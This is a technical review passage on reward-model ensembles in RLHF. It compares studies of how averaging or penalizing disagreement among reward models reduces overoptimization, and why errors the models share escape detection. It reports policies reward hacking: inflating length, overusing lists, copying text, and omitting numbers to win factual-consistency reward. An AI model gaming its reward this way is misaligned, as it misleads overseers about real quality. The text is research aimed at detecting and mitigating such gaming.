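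### What a fair comparison needs

An ensemble's advantage over a single reward model depends partly on the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on rewards from models with 220 million parameters and graded it with a larger reward model. With a KL coefficient of 0.025, the policy trained on a single reward model scored −0.35, and the policy trained on the mean of five scored 1.22. With the best coefficient for each method, the scores were 1.43 and 1.75. The ensemble still won, but tuning the coefficients removed about four fifths of its lead, because the original penalty was too weak for the single model.

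The ensemble and the single reward model it is compared with should also use about the same amount of compute. The compute for five full copies could instead train one reward model about five times as large, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models give better gold scores.

Chance also affects these comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. Their losses on held-out data were similar, but some led to overoptimization in best-of-n and others, including the one with the worst held-out loss, didn't. An ensemble can therefore look good or bad depending on which single model it is compared with, so the baseline should be an average over several single models. PPO is also random, so each reward needs several training runs.

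The judge of the final policy should not be trained on the same data as the reward models, because it could then make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to compare responses. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

These conditions test whether an ensemble is better than a single model. Testing whether disagreement among its members is useful also requires a comparison with the plain mean of its members' scores. If the mean does as well as a score penalized for disagreement, the gain came from averaging out errors and the penalty contributed nothing.

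### The strongest case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model, and their gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model in the AlpacaFarm research toolkit. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. Because human raters often disagree, they repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each ensemble had five members that shared a pretrained model and differed in their fine-tuning seed.

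For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, far more than most applications could afford. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is approximately

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 8.4 for 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, the plain mean of the ensemble overoptimized. Worst-case aggregation and the variance penalty did not. At the largest n, ensembles improved the gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones.

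These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often the ensemble method's response had a higher gold score than a single-model method's response, averaged over the five single models. All the reward models here learned from noisy labels.

| Test | Size of each reward model | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
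|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no difference. In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain at every size. In PPO, the two cautious rules beat the mean by 2 to 8 percentage points, which is the best evidence that using disagreement can improve a trained policy. The lead was smallest for the 44-million-parameter models, where each method used the KL penalty that worked best for it. At that size, the win rates also varied by about 3 points depending on which single model was the opponent.

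Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that only some members overrated, as expected from the argument for penalties.

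Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The gains remained when 35% of the labels were flipped and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

The design favors ensembles in one respect, though. The gold model supplied all the labels, and the only errors the researchers added were random. Human raters also make systematic errors, such as preferring an answer because it is long, and every ensemble member can learn those.

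The sample answers have faults that the gold score does not capture. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. A language model this small can make such mistakes without any reward hacking, and a reward model trained on human preferences does not check distances against a source.

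### Human labels and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a harder test, using human labels instead of labels from a gold model. They trained policies on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for the news task predicted whether one text follows from another, so training them required no preference pairs.

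For each task and model size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when they scored many responses to the same prompt, they often ranked different ones first. At 3 billion parameters, two reward models ranked the same summary first out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining run, and in 26% if they didn't.

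Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated one another's selections. When a single 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selections an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored them 1.96 points higher, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one model or its pretraining.

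Ensembles with separate pretraining did best in best-of-n selection. On Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter models, the selected summary beat an ordinary sample from the policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with the mean of five separately pretrained models. PaLM 2 also rated the single models significantly worse than the ensembles on both Reddit summaries and assistant replies, but the advantage of separate over shared pretraining was significant only for the summaries.

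For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy with PPO for each of several KL coefficients. The table shows the best average reward each method reached with any of these coefficients, as measured by the larger reward model. Scores can be compared only within the same task.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Mean of five, shared pretraining | Mean of five, separate pretraining |
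|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Assistant | 220 million | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Assistant | 770 million | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

The ensembles have the higher reward in every row, although the lead is negligible for the smallest summary models. Separate pretraining helped most with summary models of 770 million parameters and made almost no difference with those of 3 billion. The judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so these scores may overstate how good the policies were. On news summaries, ensembles improved the results only slightly, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

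Penalizing disagreement added very little. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean changed the best reward by less than 0.1 points in 11 of the 12 ensemble results above and lowered it by 0.19 in the other. In best-of-n, the cautious rules slightly beat the mean for the smaller summary models, but the mean was usually at or near the top. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the members' lowest score worked worse overall than the other rules, but it beat the mean in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments. Deliberately flipped labels may explain some of the difference, because they make the members disagree more to begin with.

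### Faults that every member rewarded

Some reward hacking persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policies' responses with the preference data and found that training had greatly exaggerated several patterns.

- The assistant gave about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones.
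- Reddit summaries became about twice as long. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing near that length.
- The longest passage that a summary copied from the original post also doubled in length. The preference data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that mentions no ages or dates cannot get them wrong, so this is an easy way to earn a reward for factual consistency.

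For the Reddit and news summaries, policies trained on each member alone learned the same behaviors as the policy trained on the ensemble. Training on three of the five members individually also led to the large increase in lists. The members gave these responses high scores, so averaging the scores or penalizing disagreement could not remove the incentive.

Coste and colleagues had reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. With human labels, however, ensembles made reward hacking less severe but did not eliminate it.

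### Five small models or one large one

Neither study set out to compare methods at equal compute, but Eisenstein and colleagues published enough results for an approximate comparison. Five reward models with 770 million parameters each total 3.85 billion, somewhat more than a single model with 3 billion. The table compares them, using the mean score for the ensembles and the best KL coefficient for each method in PPO.

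| Test | One model, 3 billion | Five models, 770 million each, shared pretraining | Five models, 770 million each, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, win rate | 85.3% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32, win rate | 77.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Reddit summaries, PPO, reward | 1.73 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| Assistant, PPO, reward | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.29 |

In all four tests, the large reward model did better than an ensemble of five small ones that shared a pretraining run, although the difference was tiny on the assistant task with best-of-n. When the small models were pretrained separately, the ensemble did about as well as the large model overall and clearly better on summaries with PPO, but few developers can run five pretraining jobs.

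Ensembles of five models with 220 million parameters each did worse in every test than a single model with 770 million, even though each ensemble had about 40% more parameters in total. Averaging the smaller models did not make up for what each had failed to learn. On Reddit summaries with PPO, the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately scored −0.34, while the larger single model scored 1.51.

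Coste and colleagues point out that a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model, which may be too expensive to produce, while an ensemble requires only more fine-tuning. This argument is now weaker for small reward models, because families such as Qwen 3 offer pretrained models in many sizes. It still applies to developers who already use the largest base model they can get. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles improved results at every reward model size they tested, so a developer with enough compute can use a larger reward model and ensemble it.

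### The KL penalty as a rival remedy

A stronger KL penalty is an alternative to an ensemble that requires only one reward model and no uncertainty estimate. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which made the final policy significantly worse. Worst-case aggregation and the variance penalty needed a coefficient of only 0.01, with no notable loss of quality. Without any KL penalty, both methods reduced overoptimization but did not stop it.

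Unlike the KL penalty, a penalty for disagreement applies only where the reward models differ, so it can leave the policy free to move towards responses that all the models rate highly. This makes the KL penalty less necessary, but it is still useful against errors that the models share, because it limits how far the policy can move towards them.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results show how much the advantage of an ensemble depends on this freedom. These are the rewards for the assistant trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models:

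| KL coefficient | Single model | Mean of five, shared pretraining | Mean of five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the policy stays so close to its starting point that the choice of reward hardly matters. Weakening the penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the reward for the single model and raised it for both ensembles. Developers can therefore expect little benefit from an ensemble if they change the policy only slightly, but more if they train further and the judge's scores reflect real quality.

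### Ensembles that cost less

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ensembles that need fewer computing resources keep the benefit. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model both as the policy and as the base of the reward models, and compared a single reward model with ensembles of three. The members were full copies, LoRA adapters on a shared base, or linear heads on a shared base. They measured how often GPT-4 rated the policy's answers above those of an older GPT-3 model.

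All the ensembles had higher win rates than the single model. Full copies and LoRA members did best in best-of-n with 50, 100 and 200 samples. LoRA members also did best in PPO, where the full copies did not fit into memory. The team repeated best-of-n with ten random seeds and PPO with five, but used one KL coefficient, 0.02, for every method. Some of the ensembles' advantage in PPO could therefore come from a KL penalty that was too weak for the single model.

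On a second benchmark, which scores two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble averaged 4.35 and the linear heads 4.20. The uncertainties were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be chance. The published table also gives a score of 4.16 for the ensemble of full copies, but according to the text, the team could not run that ensemble in PPO. The row may be the single-model baseline.

Zhang and colleagues used the mean score for these comparisons. Subtracting 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations from it in best-of-n made no significant difference. As with Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, the gain seems to have come from averaging.

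Zhang and colleagues report that two other projects developed similar designs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined LoRA members with a penalty for uncertainty during reinforcement learning. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave each member its own linear head on a shared base and found that this performed about as well as full copies of the model.

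### Lower risk or higher quality?

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues tested their variance-weighted KL penalty in PPO. For each combination of language model and reward model, they trained 80 policies with it and 80 with ordinary PPO. In one combination, the policy was GPT-2, the reward was the mean of ten Gemma reward models, and another reward model served as the ground truth. The policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty varied less in quality from run to run.

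More consistent results are useful, but a stronger KL penalty could explain them. The ordinary version uses a KL coefficient of 1, while the other version uses the variance as the coefficient, and Banerjee and colleagues measured average variances of 4 to 6 for similar Gemma reward models. Unless the training code rescaled the variances, the KL penalty was several times stronger for a typical response. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to their shared starting point, so they will differ less from one another whether or not the variance identifies unreliable scores. Ordinary PPO with a KL coefficient of about 5 would be a fairer baseline.

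For the other combinations, Banerjee and colleagues prompted large language models such as Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 to give each response a range of scores. They treated the middle of the range as the true reward and a random value from the range as the noisy reward. This guarantees that the errors average zero and that their variance is available to the method, so the experiment cannot show how the method handles a reward model's systematic errors.

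The latest version of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* has a better-controlled comparison. Here Banerjee and colleagues propose training on

(reward − baseline) / variance,

where the baseline is an average reward that gives less weight to uncertain scores. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The baseline is 1.59, and the resulting values are 0.35, 0.82 and −1.18. The second response now gets the strongest encouragement. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance would give 2.6, 1.95 and 0.95, and the first response would stay on top.

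The researchers trained Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion on three kinds of reward: a raw score, the raw score minus 0.1 times the variance, and the new formula. The raw score came from one of 20 heads on a shared base, and the other 19 supplied the variance. They compared the policies within the same limits on KL divergence and rescaled the new formula's rewards to about the same overall size as the raw scores. These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the new formula only makes the policy change less.

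Their measure is risk, the probability that training leaves the policy no better than it was at the start, according to AlpacaFarm's reward model. The results for Qwen were:

| KL limit | Raw score | Variance penalty | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 53.5% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

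The variance penalty was hardly better than the raw score, but dividing by the variance reduced the risk much more. For Pythia, the risk was about 16% with all three methods at a KL limit of 1. At a limit of 8, it was 37.8% with the raw score, 37.2% with the variance penalty, and 24.7% when dividing by the variance.

The penalty's poor result does not directly contradict Coste and colleagues, who subtracted it from the mean score of five separately fine-tuned models. Banerjee and colleagues subtracted it from a single head's score, so their policies did not benefit from averaging. Their experiment tested fairly directly whether the spread alone can correct a raw score, and it could not do so with this penalty.

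The paper does not report the average gold reward, so these results show lower risk but not higher average quality. For example, a method that always improves the policy by 0.01 points has no risk. One that improves it by 1 point in nine runs out of ten and worsens it by 1 point in the tenth has a 10% risk but an average gain of 0.8 points. A developer who can test the finished policy and discard a bad one might prefer the second method.

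Another reason for caution is that the reward heads were weak. They agreed with human raters on only 58.6% of held-out pairs, so there was plenty of risk to remove. A further reason is that the policies produced only one response per prompt, so the method had to use one baseline for a whole batch of different prompts, which cannot remove each prompt's arbitrary constant.

The exact percentages are also doubtful. The paper reports 76 samples for most of the Pythia results, so a probability can change only in steps of about 1.3 percentage points, but the published risks include both 16.2% and 16.3%. For Qwen, the paper reports 20 samples in one place and 60 to 69 in another, and neither fits the published percentages.

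The baseline also varied. When the researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with five heads instead of 20, the risk of training on a raw score rose from 27.7% to 48.2% at the tightest KL limit, although that method does not use the variance. Dividing by the variance still had less than half the risk of the raw score.

The same paper shows that using a poor variance estimate can be worse than using none. In simulations with known true rewards, ignoring the variance gave a risk of 3.4%. Dividing by a variance estimated from five members lowered the risk to 2.3%, but using three members raised it to 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues used three members, which did not harm their averages but would be a weak basis for dividing by the variance.

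### The results together

The table lists the main comparisons. All the reinforcement learning in it used PPO. GRPO might give different results, because its normalization changes the effect of a penalty.

| Study | Method | Single-model baseline | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five members of 44 million parameters, cautious rules | Average of five single models | Best-of-n, gold reward, noisy labels | Win: 58%, the same as the plain mean |
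| Coste and colleagues | Same | Average of five single models, best KL penalty | PPO, gold reward, noisy labels | Win: 62% to 63%, against 60% for the plain mean |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Mean of five members, 3 billion parameters each | Average single model of the same size | Best-of-n, Reddit summaries | Win: 87% to 90%, against 85% for the single model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Mean of five members | Same size, best KL penalty | PPO, Reddit summaries and assistant | Win in most cases, near tie for the smallest summary models |
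| Eisenstein and colleagues | Mean of five members of 770 million parameters, shared pretraining | One model of 3 billion parameters | Best-of-n and PPO | Loss in three tests, near tie in one |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Same, with separate pretraining | One model of 3 billion parameters | Best-of-n and PPO | About even, with one clear win |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mean of three members | Same size, same KL penalty | Best-of-n and PPO, judged by GPT-4 | Win; subtracting the spread added nothing in best-of-n |
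| Banerjee and colleagues, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* | KL charge multiplied by variance | PPO with a fixed KL coefficient | Variation among 80 policies | Less variation, possibly because of a stronger KL penalty |
| Banerjee and colleagues, *Risk-Aware Alignment* | One head minus 0.1 × variance | One head, same KL limit | PPO, risk of no improvement | Near tie |
| Banerjee and colleagues, *Risk-Aware Alignment* | One head divided by variance | One head, same KL limit | PPO, risk of no improvement | Much lower risk for Qwen, smaller gain for Pythia; average quality unknown |

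## Why disagreement misses the errors that every model shares

When every member of an ensemble overrates a response by about the same amount, as all five did with response C, the spread of their scores stays small. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error is shared in this way and how far an optimizer can exploit it. Their paper is an August 2026 preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. Its algebra is easy to check, but its experiments are small.

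### Splitting the error into two parts

Suppose J reward models score responses to the same prompt on a common scale. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the error has two parts:

error of member j = c + uⱼ.

The shared part c is the same for every member but varies from response to response. The individual part uⱼ differs between members. We assume that both parts average zero over the responses, that the individual parts are independent of c and of each other, and that they all have the same variance, Var(u).

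Averaging the members' scores leaves an error of c plus the average of the individual parts. The average of J independent terms has a variance of Var(u)/J, so

error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

To measure disagreement, subtract the mean score from each member's score. True quality and c cancel, and only the individual parts remain. The average squared difference has an expected value of

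expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

The shared part does not appear in this formula. The table compares two five-member ensembles. In both, each member has a total error variance of 1, so the members are equally accurate on their own.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A developer who preferred the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the one whose mean has more than three times the error variance.

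Disagreement within an ensemble can still flag responses where some models make large errors that the others don't share. But averaging the models' scores already reduces those errors, which may be why penalizing disagreement improved so little on the plain mean in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Disagreement between models is more useful when their shared errors cancel. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users and found that they shared 58% of their error variance. When estimating differences, the models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for absolute levels. Taking a difference removes any shared error that is equal on both sides. Likewise, errors shared by reward models are harmful only when they favor some responses to a prompt over others.

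### How many members an ensemble is worth

The correlation between two members' errors is ρ = Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). Substituting it into the first formula shows that the mean of J correlated members has the same error variance as the mean of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.6, five members count as about 1.5 independent members, and a hundred count as about 1.66. The effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many members the ensemble has. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for combinations of models with equally correlated errors.

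*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking if the members are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. This is compatible with the ceiling, because averaging more runs brings the ensemble closer to the average of all possible runs, which still contains any error that every run learns.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

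The five members gave response C scores between 3.8 and 4.2. They could give these same scores whether its true quality is 4.0 and every member is almost right, or 1.0 and every member overrates it by about 3 points.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of an ensemble's members are not enough to detect an error they all share. If we add an amount h to the true quality of each response and subtract h from every member's error, the scores stay the same. h can vary between responses but must average zero, so that the errors still average zero. Any rule that uses only the members' scores, such as the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty, therefore gives the same result whether the shared error is zero or large.

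Getting around this limit requires either information about quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption that shared errors have a particular structure. According to Afrin and Shihab, a method called CARE treats quality and the shared influences on the scores as separate hidden variables, and it can recover quality without labels if its structural assumptions hold.

### How search exploits a shared error

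In best-of-n, a response can win because it is good or because the members overrate it. The more responses the search covers, the larger the largest error among them is likely to be. For K candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overrating of the winner ≤ √(2v log K),

where v is the error variance of the mean. This leaves out any constant that the scores of all the responses to the prompt have in common. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice as large. The table shows the bound on overrating for members with a total error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

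| Candidates | One member | Five members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.94 | 1.82 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.75 | 2.58 |

Going from 4 candidates to 256 doubles the bound in every column. An ensemble with unlimited members and 256 candidates has a higher bound than a single reward model with 16 candidates.

The proof requires errors that average zero over the distribution the candidates are drawn from and are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v. It does not require the candidates' errors to be independent. The result is an upper limit, and actual losses can be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, average overrating reached at most 56% of its bound, and average loss of quality at most 12%.

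The bound also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet these conditions given the search's full history. Reinforcement learning can violate this requirement because the policy moves towards responses that the members overrate. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not claim that their bound covers a policy during training.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five public reward models. Three were built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma with 2 billion parameters, and one on Mistral with 7 billion. Two small language models generated up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. A separate reward model built on Llama supplied the gold reward.

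An ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 models with independent errors, which corresponds to an error correlation between 0.52 and 0.56. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the ensemble reduced the overrating of the selected response by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. Because the study compared just one ensemble with one single model, some of the gain may come from adding the Gemma and Mistral models rather than from averaging.

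A second audit avoided this problem by testing all 31 combinations of the five reward models. It measured quality by checking final answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem. About 3% of its solutions were correct, and 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct solution.

Choosing solutions by their mean score across all five reward models gave a correct solution for 12 of the 44 problems that the search could have solved. A single model averaged about 9, and random choice would have averaged about 4. Using the lowest of the five scores gave 13, as did penalizing disagreement, but a difference of one problem is too small to count as evidence. Averaging helped, but even the best rules missed 31 problems.

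Afrin and Shihab also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for three rounds of DPO, using preference labels from the ensemble's mean score. One version used prompts on which the reward models disagreed most, and the other used random prompts. Over three training seeds, a separate judge scored the disagreement version higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment is too small to show whether selecting by disagreement helps.

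### When a noisy gold reward looks like shared error

The first audit measured each member's error by subtracting a gold reward from the member's score. This method can overestimate the shared error if the gold reward is wrong. For example, if the gold reward underrates a response by 1 point and every ensemble member scores it correctly, every member appears to overrate the response by 1 point.

If the gold reward equals true quality plus independent noise η, every member's measured error is its true error minus the same η. This increases the apparent shared error variance by Var(η) without changing the disagreement. For five members with a total error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the error variance of the mean is 0.68. A gold reward with a noise variance of 0.5 raises the measured variance to 1.18 and lowers the effective number from 1.47 to 1.27. The real effective number in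 the first audit may therefore be higher than 1.5.

A second, independent check corrects this. The developer measures the error of the mean twice, once against each check, and computes the covariance of the two measurements:

Cov(error − η₁, error − η₂) = Var(error).

The other terms vanish if the noise in each check is independent of the noise in the other and of the ensemble's error. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. As they increased the noise variance from 0.25 to 1, the estimate from one check rose from 0.871 to 1.626, but the estimate from two checks stayed between 0.622 and 0.623.

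Real checks may not be independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both models measured quality with independent noise, their scores should not be negatively correlated. An answer key and a reward model would be a more credible pair of independent checks.

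If the gold reward makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the measured error is too low. For example, if both overrate lists by 2 points, the measured error is zero. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one language model to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

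### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared error is the pretrained model that the ensemble members are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love".

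They then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings. The gap narrowed at first but stabilized about a third of the way through training. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. If all the members of an ensemble start from Gemma, they are likely to share its leaning and disagree little about it. The question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer, though, so these results show a shared leaning rather than a shared error.

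Malik and colleagues found a related bias in which reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after accounting for the preference data. This matters little when all the candidates come from the same language model, but it can distort comparisons between candidates from different models.

Training on the same preference data is a second source of shared errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same Skywork dataset. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate that feature. Three people compared each exaggerated version with a plain one. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time, so on average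 more than two of the four were wrong about each pair, despite their different base models.

Raters' preferences can make shared errors hard to avoid. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, raters chose the formatted response 65.5% of the time when only one was formatted, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model that learns these tendencies fits its data correctly, so training pushes every ensemble member to learn them. The reward models also exaggerated these tendencies. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with those of the human judges.

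### Do more varied members help?

Building the ensemble from separately pretrained models helped in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, but some faults remained. Studies of language models from different companies suggest why.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. For a second set of 349 models, answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their architectures and companies differed.

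*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and its cause remains open. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would make models agree on them even without shared training, but shared errors weaken an ensemble whatever their cause.

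Judging preference pairs is closer to reward scoring than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. Together, the nine judges amounted to only 1.99 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%, although finding that judge requires labeled data.

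Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their effective number was 2.18, and it fell to 1.93 with only the best judge from each family. Disagreement still carried some information, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the questions that divided the judges and on 9.1% of those on which all nine agreed. But independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

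How often models share errors depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 math problems. They were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and the study traced four of those six errors to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied.

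Even on math, a policy may learn to exploit a varied set of evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgment of four language models: the Qwen policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average judgment kept rising. The result shows that using different model families does not by itself prevent reward hacking, although these evaluators were general language models rather than trained reward models.

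### Checking against an outside source

A check that does not depend on the reward models can catch errors they all share. For math and code, an answer key or a set of tests can identify a wrong response even when the whole ensemble rates it highly. A developer can include the check in the reward or apply it to a sample of responses to estimate the shared error. These checks are limited because many tasks have no answer key, and a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

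Fresh human labels cover more tasks and can correct errors that occur because the reward models never saw similar responses, but they can't correct errors that come from the raters' own habits. If raters prefer lists regardless of content, new labels will reflect the same preference. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on three language tasks, about twice that of the language models. The estimate is based on taking the majority label of 100 raters as correct, so it excludes mistakes that most people make.

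If a developer sends only high-disagreement responses to raters, the raters will see B but not C. The sample should also include responses with high scores and little disagreement, because optimization favors them and the spread cannot flag them. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained policies on rewards from several language-model judges, warns that discarding high-disagreement responses can remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

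A small sample can reveal an obvious fault, but guaranteeing that the remaining error is small takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify their reward models on math problems with 80 pairs of responses. Their error bounds were no tighter than the score range already implied, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

Targeted training data can reduce a shared error, but only after someone has noticed it. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models further training on comparisons in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses. This lowered the models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

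### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

A developer can also collect labels for the responses that the policy produces during training, retrain the reward models on them, and then continue training the policy. If all the ensemble members overrated a new kind of response because none had seen it, the new labels can correct them all.

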